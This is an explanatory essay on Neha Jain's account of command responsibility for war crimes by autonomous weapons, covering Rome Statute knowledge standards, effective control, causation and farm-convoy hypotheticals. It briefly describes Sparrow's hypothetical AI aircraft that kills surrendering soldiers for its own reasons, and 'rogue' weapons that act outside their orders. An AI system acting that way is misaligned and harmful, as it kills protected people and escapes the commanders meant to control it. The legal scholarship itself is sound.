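# Neha Jain on command responsibility for harms caused by autonomous weapons

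## What does command responsibility require, and why did Jain turn to it?

Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is a doctrine of international criminal law. It makes a military commander, or a civilian with comparable authority, liable for crimes that subordinates commit and that the superior fails to prevent or punish. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, the legal scholar Neha Jain (2016) asked who can bear individual responsibility when such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and she examined command responsibility as one possible answer.

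Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapons system (AWS) to destroy tanks on a contested road, and it instead kills the passengers of a row of civilian buses. Nobody ordered or expected that attack. If a soldier had knowingly fired on civilian buses, prosecutors would have an ordinary war crimes case. Here they have trouble finding a defendant, because most crimes require a particular state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element or mens rea. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge by default. The accused must have meant to bring about the result or been aware that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who expected the system to hit tanks meets neither condition. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) concludes that accidents involving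 any military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people behind the system had no such intent or knowledge.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) gave the classic argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame in *Killer Robots*. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It might do so because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or to avenge other robots. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he asks who could be held responsible for these.

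Programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes picks the wrong target, the risk passes to whoever deploys it. A system that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks blaming the machine would be pointless, because punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that a victim's grieving family could recognise as suffering, and he sees no prospect of that for the foreseeable future.

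The remaining candidate for responsibility is the officer who orders the weapon's use. Officers who order long-range artillery fire already accept the risk that shells will land off target, and they stay responsible when it happens. Sparrow allows that this approach may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He denies that it works for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the attack without determining it, and the officer would be punished for decisions he or she did not control. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to answer for what they do. Deploying such a weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

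Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that Sparrow overlooked the possibility that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. This has some appeal as a way to assign moral blame, but it is of little use to a prosecutor, because a promise to take the blame is not evidence of what the person intended or knew when the buses burned.

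### A criminal lawyer's approach

In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, the legal philosopher John Danaher (2017) complains that the debate after Sparrow often left out the law. He points out that courts have long dealt with people who do wrong through others, and he welcomes Jain's chapter as an exception.

Jain had spent years on that subject. Her 2014 book, *Perpetrators and Accessories in International Criminal Law*, is about how to assign individual responsibility for collective crimes. The European University Institute's *Neha Jain*, a 2020 curriculum vitae, lists two earlier articles on what makes someone a perpetrator rather than a helper when others carry out the killing. She taught at the University of Minnesota from 2012 and at the European University Institute in Florence from 2019. She is now Professor of Law at Northwestern University and Deputy Director of its Buffett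 Institute for Global Affairs, according to Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's *Neha Jain*. She wrote the chapter on weapons while at Minnesota. Bhuta, Beck and colleagues published it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection that grew out of an April 2014 workshop in Florence.

Criminal law normally judges individuals for what they themselves did. Jain starts from cases that are hard to judge this way: crimes by groups, harm by a dangerous animal or a corporation, and acts by people whom the law exempts from blame, such as children. An AWS raises the difficulties of all of them. She describes its actions as partly those of a weapon and partly those of a combatant. This matters because a soldier is responsible for the shots he fires from a rifle, while a commander is responsible for a soldier's acts under different rules, which require proof of different things. If an AWS is partly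 a weapon and partly a combatant, it is not obvious which rules apply.

She also considers the conduct of an AWS inherently unpredictable and dangerous, and she expects several people to be candidates for responsibility at once. She borrows a list of them from Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur: programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the system and the political leaders who authorise it. No single theory of liability covers them all, so she proposes "a web of overlapping chains of responsibility", some criminal and some civil. In the case of the buses, the maker of a faulty sensor might owe compensation and the officer who sent the weapon down a road full of refugees might face a criminal trial, without either outcome ruling out the other.

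### Strong and emergent autonomy

How far removed the officer is from the attack depends on what "autonomous" means. Jain distinguishes two senses of the word, which Danaher quotes from the chapter.

A machine has strong autonomy if it can act for "reasons that are internal to it" and in light of its own experience. Sparrow's aircraft, for example, understood the situation, weighed the burden of keeping prisoners and decided to kill them. Such a machine resembles a human agent, although it may lack whatever else an agent needs to be blameworthy.

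Emergent autonomy is closer to what engineers mean by autonomy. The machine's behaviour depends on sensor data, which can be unpredictable, and on probabilistic reasoning that it uses to learn and correct errors. It needs no motives. The US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, which Sparrow described in 2007, illustrates the sensor part of this definition. This planned munition would search 33 square miles with laser radar, identify targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles, and select one of three warhead configurations for the attack. Suppose a similar munition, with some capacity to learn added, classifies the row of buses as a column of armour. It had no reason of its own for killing civilians, but it processed a scene its designers had not anticipated and produced a result nobody expected.

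Sparrow was partly willing to leave this second kind of case to the artillery rule. For a criminal lawyer it is, if anything, the harder of the two, because an officer can deserve blame for accepting a risk without having the intent or knowledge that Article 30 requires.

### Acting through someone else

The most direct legal way to hold an officer responsible for a crime someone else physically carries out is indirect perpetration, which means committing a crime by using another agent as an instrument. Common-law countries have a counterpart called innocent agency. Danaher illustrates it with a woman who mixes poison into the sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent even though he does the physical act, and the law treats his mother as the killer.

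German law has worked the idea out in most detail. It distinguishes the *Hintermann*, the person behind the act, from the *Vordermann*, the person in front who carries it out. (Danaher's post reverses these labels.) The person behind must dominate the will of the person in front, and can do so by coercion, by exploiting a mistake, or by controlling an organisation that will carry out the plan. Article 25(3)(a) of the International Criminal Court's statute has its own version, which covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

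On Danaher's account of Jain's argument, a strongly autonomous machine could take the child's place. It acts but cannot properly bear blame, and the officer who used it is the perpetrator. However, a machine is not obviously "another person", so a court would have to read the provision generously or wait for an amendment. Paola Gaeta, a scholar of international criminal law, has also argued for adapting indirect perpetration so that autonomous weapons count as "unwitting intermediaries", according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

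The bigger limit on indirect perpetration is the mental element. The person behind the act must have intended what the instrument did, or known that it would do it. The poisoner clearly meets this requirement, and so does an officer who sends a machine out to kill prisoners. An officer who sends it to patrol a road, and later learns that it killed prisoners, which nobody had authorised, does not, so a prosecutor cannot rely on indirect perpetration. Danaher reads Jain as turning to command responsibility at this point because it deals with superiors who did not order the crime.

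### What the statutes require

Prosecutors have often used the doctrine in just this way with human subordinates. Alessandra Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, calls it a "fall-back" for cases against leaders whose direct part in a crime is hard to prove, although she opposes extending it to machines. She traces its first appearance in a treaty to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977. The definitions since then differ in wording and share three elements:

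- a relationship of superior and subordinate;
- the superior's knowledge of the crime, or constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge that the law attributes to the superior because of the information available or the inquiries that were due;
- the superior's failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

The superior-subordinate relationship depends on effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinates' crimes or to refer them to the authorities, and a title alone does not establish the relationship.

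The shortest versions of command responsibility are in the statutes of the two 1990s tribunals. Under Article 7(3) of the UN Security Council's *Statute of the International Tribunal* (1993), which set up the court for the former Yugoslavia, a subordinate's crime does not relieve the superior of responsibility if the superior "knew or had reason to know" that the subordinate was about to commit it or had done so, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish the perpetrators. Article 6(3) of the UN Security Council's *Statute of the International Criminal Tribunal* for Rwanda is almost identical. Neither distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

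Article 28(a) of the International Criminal Court's statute covers military commanders and people who effectively act as military commanders, such as the leader of a rebel force. Article 28(b) covers all other superiors. Both require the superior to take every necessary and reasonable step that he or she can to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer the matter to the competent authorities. The two paragraphs differ as follows.

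| | Military commanders, Article 28(a) | Civilian superiors, Article 28(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose crimes | "forces" under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control | "subordinates" under the superior's effective authority and control |
| Knowledge | knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" | knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
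| Connection with the superior's work | no separate requirement | the crimes concerned activities within the superior's "effective responsibility and control" |

The middle row matters most for weapons. Danaher reads the military wording as a negligence standard, under which a commander is at fault for failing to notice a risk that a reasonable commander would have noticed. The civilian wording comes closer to recklessness, which means being aware of a substantial risk and disregarding it. A minister who never read the file might therefore escape liability in a case where a general would not.

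Unlike the tribunals' statutes, Article 28 also requires that the crimes happened "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. Galand, Hunter and Utmelidze (2016), in *International Criminal Law Guidelines*, point out that no earlier international definition had required causation. They divide the paragraph on military commanders into six requirements. There must be a crime within the Court's jurisdiction, and it must have resulted from the accused's poor control. The accused must have been a military commander or effectively acted as one, and must have had effective control over the forces that committed the crime. The accused must also have failed to take the required measures, and must have known or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crime.

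The threshold for command responsibility is lower than for indirect perpetration, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses in a fact sheet that this is not strict liability, in which a person is guilty regardless of what they knew or did. Spadaro reports that the prevailing view among scholars and judges is that the superior is responsible for the subordinate's crime itself, not for a lesser offence of neglecting a duty.

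### What the doctrine adds for a machine

Sparrow's aircraft shows what Jain could gain from command responsibility. Suppose that it had fired on surrendering troops a week earlier, and that its commander read the report but sent it out on patrol again with no new restrictions. If it attacked surrendering troops again, a charge of indirect perpetration would probably fail, because the commander neither wanted a second massacre nor could be sure of one. Under Article 28(a), the prosecutor would instead argue that the commander should have known another attack was coming and could have grounded the aircraft but did not. This argument makes two large assumptions, that a court would accept the aircraft as a subordinate and that it would accept the attack as a crime. If it did, the commander would be answering for his or her own failure to act, which partly answers Sparrow's complaint about punishing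 people for decisions they did not control.

Command responsibility fits the case of the munition that mistook buses for tanks less well. It also has an advantage over indirect perpetration here, because a court would have to lower the mental element of indirect perpetration to hold a merely careless officer liable, whereas Article 28(a) already covers carelessness. But the doctrine assumes a subordinate whose crimes the superior could have foreseen. Danaher thinks this assumption may hold for a strongly autonomous machine, which acts for reasons a commander can try to understand, but may not for one whose behaviour emerges from its sensors and statistics.

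## How does Jain apply the knowledge requirement to a machine that cannot be predicted?

A commander who did not order an attack can be liable for it only if he or she knew it was coming or had constructive knowledge of it. Courts have disagreed about how much warning constructive knowledge requires, and all of those cases involved human subordinates. The disagreement matters more when the subordinate is a machine, which may give no warning that a person would recognise.

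### What courts count as a warning

The Yugoslavia tribunal settled the meaning of "had reason to know" in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees. In 2001 the appeals judges held that a superior had reason to know only if information was available that would have put him on notice of the crimes. They rejected the prosecutors' argument that a superior should be liable for neglecting to find out what subordinates were doing. The information could be general, such as a report that some soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission. The superior did not need to have read it, so an unopened report on his desk could be enough.

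Two later appeals dealt with how specific and how alarming the information must be. In the 2003 appeal of Milorad Krnojelac, a prison warden, the judges held that knowing about beatings alone did not give a superior reason to know about torture. The superior also had to have some sign that guards were beating prisoners for a purpose such as extracting confessions. In the 2008 appeal of Pavle Strugar, whose forces shelled the old town of Dubrovnik, the judges held that the trial court had wrongly required knowledge of a clear and strong risk. Sufficiently alarming information about a lesser risk was enough to oblige him to inquire.

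In 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) read "should have known" as a negligence standard and contrasted it with the Čelebići rule. They were sending to trial the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese rebel leader whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic. Under this standard, a military commander has an active duty to find out what the troops are doing, whether or not information is available at the time. A prosecutor can therefore rely on evidence of the commander's own carelessness, such as failing to set up a reporting system or follow up a rumour.

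However, the judges did not need this reading, because they sent Bemba to trial on the basis that he actually knew of the crimes. The 2016 trial judgment convicted him on the same basis, relying on evidence such as his regular contact with field commanders and media reports. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018 on other grounds. Kolomeitz (2023), in *How Long the Shadow?*, a thesis on command responsibility in Australian law, takes the case law to have established that "should have known" is akin to negligence. That is probably right, although the Bemba judges never had to convict anyone under that standard.

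For civilian superiors, the prosecutor must show that the superior consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. Minutes showing that a minister heard about the crimes and changed the subject would be good evidence. In 1999 the Rwanda tribunal borrowed this wording to judge Clément Kayishema, a regional prefect. Its judges did not think a civilian superior had to keep track of everything his subordinates were doing.

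The difference between the tribunals helps explain two conflicting descriptions of the doctrine in writing about autonomous weapons. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, describe it as covering subordinates' foreseeable violations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, foreseeability is at most a side issue, and the commander must have had actual information pointing to that type of violation. The second description fits the Yugoslavia tribunal's cases well, but on the 2009 reading of the Rome Statute it is too generous to commanders, who may be liable because they had no information and did not look for any.

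### Recklessness and negligence

As Danaher describes her chapter, Jain finds command responsibility easier to apply to strongly autonomous machines, which act for their own reasons. If such a machine has begun to treat prisoners as a burden, its commander has much the same warning as the commander of an angry platoon, so the doctrine can apply.

A machine with emergent autonomy may give no such sign. It adapts to its surroundings in ways that its commanders, and perhaps its developers, cannot explain. Danaher adds that commanders will be less willing and less able to second-guess it. Commanders may know that it sometimes makes mistakes but have no reason to expect a particular one. Liability then has to rest on recklessness or negligence, and lawyers disagree about what each requires.

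Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, but a commander and a judge may disagree about which risks are substantial. The commander may regard a one in fifty chance of hitting civilians as ordinary in war, while the judge finds it appalling. If the commander's opinion decides the matter, a commander who has grown used to civilian deaths is harder to convict than a squeamish one. A court can avoid this problem by requiring only that the commander recognised some risk and deciding for itself whether that risk was substantial, but it may then be holding soldiers to the standards of civilian life.

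It is also unclear how precisely the commander must have foreseen the harm. Every commander knows that weapons kill bystanders, so recklessness is easy to prove if awareness of that general danger is enough. If the commander must have foreseen harm to the particular group that was hit, recklessness is nearly impossible to prove against someone who deployed an emergently autonomous machine. A court could sensibly take a middle position, similar to the approach in Krnojelac, and ask whether the commander foresaw the kind of mistake the machine made.

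Negligence depends on what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, but nobody has much experience to draw on when a machine does something unprecedented. Danaher points out that a reasonable commander will always foresee some risk from a lethal weapon. If that were enough, almost every deployment that went wrong would be negligent. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, sees a similar choice in applying "should have known" to machines. Courts could demand considerable foresight and technical understanding, or make allowances for the system's unpredictability. The Justice in Conflict post suggests that constructive knowledge may stop making sense as a concept when commanders neither control nor fully understand what they deploy.

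Danaher's account and Jain's published summary don't make clear which standard, if any, she endorses. Spadaro cites Jain's chapter among works that propose new forms of command responsibility to cover crimes by machines, and distinguishes these from works that stretch the existing doctrine by interpretation.

### A convoy of farm vehicles

Suppose an army uses a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Its software has learned to recognise military trucks. During the harvest it hits a convoy of tractors and covered trailers and kills nine people. The colonel who ordered the launch and the defence minister who approved the weapon both expected it to hit army trucks. Suppose also that a court would treat the munition as a subordinate and the strike as a crime, although critics dispute both.

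In one version of the case, test logs recorded that the munition mistook covered farm trailers for army trucks about a quarter of the time. If the logs reached the colonel's headquarters, he had reason to know, even if he never opened the file. If they stayed with the manufacturer, he is probably not liable under the Čelebići standard, because the information was not available to him. The Rome Statute's military standard is stricter. A commander who sends a new weapon over farmland at harvest time without asking for the test results has failed to find out something he could easily have learned. The minister is liable only if somebody gave her the results and she disregarded them. Being told in a briefing note that target identification "needs further work" would probably not be enough, because that does not clearly indicate attacks on civilians.

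Logs of this kind could make such cases easier to investigate than many cases involving human soldiers. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest that digital logs could help investigators trace conduct to particular people, although the software's opacity makes evidence about an incident harder to collect and assess.

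Coco discusses a similar example. A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city even though it has previously mistaken civilians for combatants, and it destroys a school. He thinks the general could be directly liable for attacking civilians if the applicable law accepts recklessness. A prosecutor who could bring that charge would not need command responsibility. The doctrine is more useful at the ICC, where Article 30 makes the direct charge much harder.

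Suppose the colonel knew only that the munition had misidentified three per cent of the vehicles in its trials, and nobody had recorded what those vehicles were. This is weak evidence that he had reason to know. A report of drunken soldiers is also general, but it is a warning of misconduct, whereas the misidentified vehicles might all have been tanks or other military vehicles. On the reasoning in Krnojelac, he would have reason to know only if he had some sign that the errors included civilian vehicles.

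Under the "should have known" standard, much depends on where the colonel used the weapon. Over an empty desert, he might have had no reason to inquire further. Over a farm road in August, a reasonable commander would want to know what kinds of errors made up the three per cent. Even without understanding neural networks, a colonel could ask whether anyone had tested the munition on tractors. The minister is not liable in either place, because an unexplained error rate does not clearly indicate a crime.

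Whether the colonel was reckless depends on how precisely he had to foresee the harm. He knew that the munition made mistakes, but not this kind. Jonathan Kwik, a scholar of the law of war, calls acting on such vague awareness "generic risk-taking" and recommends technical training for commanders as a remedy, according to Justice in Conflict. Training might also make prosecutions easier, since a trained commander has less excuse for not asking what kinds of mistakes a weapon makes.

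Finally, suppose the failure had no precedent. The munition had passed every test, including tests on farm vehicles, and it failed because dust and low sunlight made the trailers look unlike anything in its training data. No information about this problem existed, so the colonel did not have reason to know and the minister had none to disregard. The colonel also escapes liability under the "should have known" standard, unless the court describes the risk so broadly that any failure counts, on the theory that he should have expected a learning machine to do something terrible sooner or later. That comes close to strict liability. Coco thinks lawmakers could adopt such a rule, but that reading it into existing law might go too far. The colonel can use this defence only once, because the burning of the first convoy warns him that it could happen again.

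### Lowering the mental element

Galand and colleagues point out that Article 28(a) is an exception to Article 30's rule of intent and knowledge. Its mental element therefore does not need to be lowered for command responsibility to cover the careless colonel who never asked for the test logs.

It is less clear how much fault the war crimes themselves require. The ICRC's commentary on the First Additional Protocol treats an attack on civilians as wilful if the attacker is not certain of the result but accepts that it may happen, though not if the attacker is only negligent. Coco notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal followed this approach, while the ICC's general rule is stricter. Bo and colleagues say it is still debated whether recklessness about an attack's effects is enough for a war crime, and they think the unpredictability of autonomous weapons makes that debate more pressing.

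The knowledge requirement also varies under national law. Australia's criminal code uses recklessness where the Rome Statute has "should have known", and Kolomeitz warns that the two therefore cover different conduct. A colonel who never asked for the logs and had no idea there was a problem could be guilty under the Rome Statute but not under Australian law.

Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes a separate crime of negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems. It would apply to people responsible for the design, deployment or operational control of fully AI weapons if their negligence caused unlawful harm or a substantial risk of it. One advantage is that the prosecutor could charge the colonel with his own negligence without having to argue that the munition committed a crime.

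Danaher raises the objection that making liability too easy could have a chilling effect on the development and use of autonomous weapons. Campaigners against the weapons would welcome that, but it could also deprive the world of any benefits the technology has, which Danaher compares with those claimed for self-driving cars. He does not make clear whether the objection is Jain's or his own. It is a serious objection to punishing the colonel for an unprecedented failure, because he could avoid that risk only by never using the weapon. It is much weaker against a duty to ask for test results, which takes little effort and which any army that wants its weapons to work should impose anyway.

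### Heller and Bo on mistakes in war

The harm done by deterring armies from using autonomous weapons also depends on whether the weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, expects the weapons to be more accurate than soldiers. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that biases and negative emotions lead soldiers to misjudge targets, and that machines would not have these weaknesses.

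Heller also thinks critics overstate the accountability gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he mistakes it for an enemy tank commits no war crime. Neither does a soldier who fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians, as long as he did not suspect it might malfunction. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons pose a special problem only if they leave a larger gap than human soldiers do. He does not think the accountability objection is strong, because he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

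Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, replied to him in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She doubts the claim about accuracy because an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new conditions, states have not agreed on how much error is tolerable, and few statistics on human targeting errors exist for comparison. She also denies that the existing gap is inevitable, attributing it partly to laws aimed mainly at intended harm and to a lack of political will. She asks whether people use the word "mistake" to conceal failures throughout the targeting process.

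Bo expects the mental element for unlawful attacks to shift towards knowledge and risk. Courts would ask whether the user could foresee and understand the danger of unintended harm to civilians. She also expects the law to focus more on failures to act as people increasingly supervise weapons rather than fire them. Both changes would bring the law of war crimes closer to Jain's concerns about recklessness and negligence. But Bo is wary of treating the commander as the obvious defendant. In some aviation cases, pilots still took the blame for accidents even as automated systems did more of the flying.

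The farm convoy gives some support to each of them. Heller's comparison fits an unprecedented failure, which resembles a reliable missile malfunctioning. It fits less well if the army had already recorded the error and every copy of the munition was likely to repeat it. That case is closer to an officer assigning a gunner he knows cannot tell tractors from trucks. Yet that officer might escape command responsibility too, because the gunner's honest mistake is not a crime. Heller is therefore right that the gap is not new, but it is hard to see why that officer should go free either.

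### Compensation without criminal fault

In her summary, Jain considers crimes that result from malfunctioning, faulty programming or incorrect deployment. Only incorrect deployment is likely to be the commander's doing. She proposes overlapping chains of criminal and civil responsibility, but does not say in the summary who would pay under the civil ones or what victims would have to prove.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that nobody can or should be criminally liable if no person acted intentionally or recklessly. She would instead hold states responsible for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons. On this view, the colonel who was merely careless about the test logs should not face a criminal trial, but his government should pay for the deaths.

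Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) is more sceptical about civil remedies. It lists obstacles to suing the military and weapons manufacturers, including the manufacturers' legal immunities. It also considers compensating victims without proof of fault, but objects that compensation is not accountability. That objection is persuasive if somebody ignored the logs. But if the failure had no precedent, there may be no guilty person to convict, and no-fault compensation would at least spare the nine families from having to prove how the software went wrong.

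## Can a commander prevent or punish what a machine does?

A commander who should have foreseen an attack is liable only if he or she could have done something about it. According to Danaher, Jain would apply this rule to machines much as courts apply it to soldiers. The commander must have effective control over the machine at the time of the violation, and the commander's failure must be causally connected to what the machine did.

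Spadaro reads the chapter as more radical, and cites pages 314 to 315 for its "new configurations of the doctrine". On Danaher's account, however, Jain applies the ordinary elements of command responsibility to a strongly autonomous machine, and the only change to the law Danaher mentions is a lower mental element for indirect perpetration. His summary is brief, and Jain's title includes the phrase "new frameworks", so Spadaro may mean a proposal he left out. But when Spadaro discusses proposals to modify the doctrine at the end of her article, she cites another scholar, Peter Margulies, as her example.

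### Control over a weapon and control over a soldier

In Bemba's 2016 trial judgment, the judges listed ten signs that a commander has effective control over forces. Several apply easily to a loitering munition: the commander's official position and actual tasks, the power to give orders, the capacity to ensure they are followed, the authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them, and control over weapons and communications equipment. The power to reorganise units and control over finances might apply with some effort. The remaining signs make little sense for a machine: the power to promote, discipline or replace members of the force (though a machine can be replaced), the capacity to represent the group in negotiations, and a public profile as a representative of its ideology.

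In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) think most of the signs apply to software that chooses and attacks targets on computer networks. Soldiers make their own decisions but are still subordinates, because they work within a system through which commanders plan operations, give orders, monitor what happens and correct mistakes. Autonomous weapons work within the same system. The difference, in their view, is that commanders control soldiers through personal and institutional means and control machines through technical ones.

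Spadaro first objects that command responsibility governs relations between people. Commanders decide where and when to use every weapon and can withdraw any of them, yet nobody considers a howitzer a subordinate. The law imposes obligations on combatants, and a weapon, as an object, cannot have any. When commanders train soldiers, they also assume that the soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, which no weapon has. One detail of the Bemba list supports her, since it treats control over weapons as evidence that a commander controls people.

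This objection applies to Jain as well as to Buchan and Tsagourias, because she treats an AWS as part weapon and part combatant, and Spadaro denies that anything can be in between. Spadaro's argument is stronger on the current wording of Article 28, which refers to "forces" and "subordinates". The reasons behind the doctrine support her less clearly, since a commander's power to stop a massacre matters for the same reason whether soldiers or machines are about to carry it out.

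Even if a machine can be a subordinate, the commander may not control it effectively. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so the worm's operators could not communicate with it once it was inside. In such cases, they say, a prosecutor would have to prove effective control on the facts.

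They also distinguish a weapon that carries out an order badly because it misreads its data from a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside its orders. The commander may still control the first, but they think command responsibility cannot arise for the second. This is awkward for Jain's argument about strong autonomy, because Sparrow's aircraft, which kills surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, might give its commander an intelligible warning and still count as rogue. But excluding all rogue weapons seems too broad. The legal test is whether the commander can prevent or punish, and a commander who can ground the aircraft after its first massacre can prevent a second, whatever its motives.

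### Timing and causation

The ICC's pre-trial judges held in 2009 that a suspect must have had effective control at least when the crimes were about to happen. A soldier who loses radio contact can remain under his commander's control because the commander can discipline him when he returns. A loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, so if nobody can recall it after launch, a defence lawyer could argue that control ended at launch. The prosecutor's best answer is probably that the crime was already about to happen when the commander ordered the launch. That is persuasive if the munition strikes within minutes, but less so if it waits for weeks.

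Long delays raise another problem because command may change before the attack. Suppose an officer plants a logic bomb, a piece of code that stays dormant until a condition triggers it, and hands over command a month before the code shuts down a hospital. International courts have refused to hold new commanders liable for crimes that happened under their predecessors. In this case the attack happens under the new commander, and Buchan and Tsagourias think she must try to stop it if she learns of the code in time. They would also go beyond the case law by requiring a new commander to reassess, reprogram or retire a weapon that committed a crime before she arrived.

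The courts disagree about causation. The Yugoslavia tribunal did not require it, according to its judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, as quoted by Case Matrix Network, which collects case law. Article 28 appears to require causation, but judges at the ICC have not agreed on what that means. The Bemba trial judges accepted a "but for" test as one possible test. It asks whether the crimes would have happened if the commander had acted properly. On appeal, two of the five judges thought Article 28 requires causation and two thought it does not, according to the blog Global Military Justice Reform (2018), which counted the votes before the fifth judge's opinion was available.

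Buchan and Tsagourias point out that failing to punish a crime cannot cause it, since the crime has already happened. Causation can therefore matter only when a commander fails to prevent a crime. In those cases, they would infer causation from the commander's inaction. In their view, an officer who notices a fault in the code, could have it fixed and does nothing has caused the crimes that follow.

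A stricter test might not be much of an obstacle either. When soldiers commit a massacre, a court has to guess whether a sterner order would have changed their minds. If a munition has recorded its sensor data, engineers can run the data through corrected software and see whether the munition would still have attacked. If the software's behaviour is partly random, they can repeat the run many times and estimate how likely the attack would have been. Such an estimate would fit the standard of the two appeal judges who required causation, who asked whether it was highly probable that the crimes would not have happened if the commander had done his duty.

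### Measures before and during an attack

Article 28 requires commanders to prevent crimes, repress them and refer them to the authorities. The ICC's pre-trial judges associated these three duties with the periods before, during and after a crime. A commander who could have prevented a crime cannot make up for failing to do so by punishing the culprits later. Commanders have to take only necessary and reasonable measures, meaning those that suit the purpose and are within their actual power. The trial judges in the Čelebići case said that international law cannot oblige a superior to do the impossible.

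To prevent crimes by soldiers, a commander can train them in the laws of war, obtain reports on their conduct, postpone operations and remove violent people from the unit. Many of these measures have technical equivalents for autonomous weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander should make sure the weapon has been tested and protected against tampering. The commander should also limit where and for how long it operates, give it a list of protected targets and supervise it in real time. They do not expect commanders to check every line of code, but a commander must understand the weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law and to intervene if necessary.

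In the farm convoy case, the colonel could have taken several such measures, such as forbidding launches over farmland during the harvest, shortening the munition's flight, or requiring an operator to approve each target. All of these were easy to take, and the first would have saved the nine people even if nobody had understood why the software mistook trailers for trucks. A commander who can't predict a machine's mistakes can sometimes still prevent them by keeping it away from places where they would kill civilians.

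Supervision is less reliable because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns, an autonomous military system may operate without communications and act faster than a commander can intervene. Buchan and Tsagourias make the same point about cyber weapons, which may select and attack a target within nanoseconds. An officer monitoring such a weapon has no realistic chance of stopping the attack, and the law does not require the impossible. The commander's duty therefore falls almost entirely before launch, and includes deciding not to launch. If a cyber weapon starts to malfunction on an enemy network and the commander cannot reach it, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that he or she may have to warn the enemy.

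The appeal in Bemba's case affects how much a court can demand of a commander. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the judges acquitted him by three votes to two, largely because the majority thought the trial judges had assessed his measures unfairly. Global Military Justice Reform's *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) quotes the majority as saying that a commander's measures "cannot be faulted merely because of shortfalls in their execution". The majority also criticised the trial judges for not fully appreciating how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate and prosecute crimes by troops in a foreign country.

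A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objects that Article 28 demands "all" necessary and reasonable measures and that the majority's ruling set the bar quite low. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* points out that the trial judges had considered Bemba's distance from his troops and found that he could still act.

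The remark about shortfalls is probably the more important part for an AWS. By analogy, a colonel who orders a proper test on farm vehicles may have done enough even if the technicians carry it out badly, unless he knows about the problem and can correct it. The point about remoteness should help him less. Although a munition out of radio contact is remote, the colonel makes his most important decisions at his own headquarters before the launch, whereas Bemba had difficulty investigating crimes abroad.

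### Punishing a machine

Spadaro objects that a commander can never punish an AWS, because he has no disciplinary power over it and cannot refer it to a prosecutor. She argues that effective control is the ability to carry out a superior's duties, so a superior who can never repress or refer a machine's crimes does not have effective control over it. Without that control, there is no superior-subordinate relationship.

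Buchan and Tsagourias reply that repression is broader than punishment. The Bemba trial judges defined "repress" with words such as "restrain" and "keep or hold back". A commander can restrain a machine by having programmers correct the fault, or by withdrawing the weapon until it is safe to use. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves any of the purposes of punishment, which she lists as retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation. But withdrawing a weapon does incapacitate it, and correcting its software can reform every copy at once.

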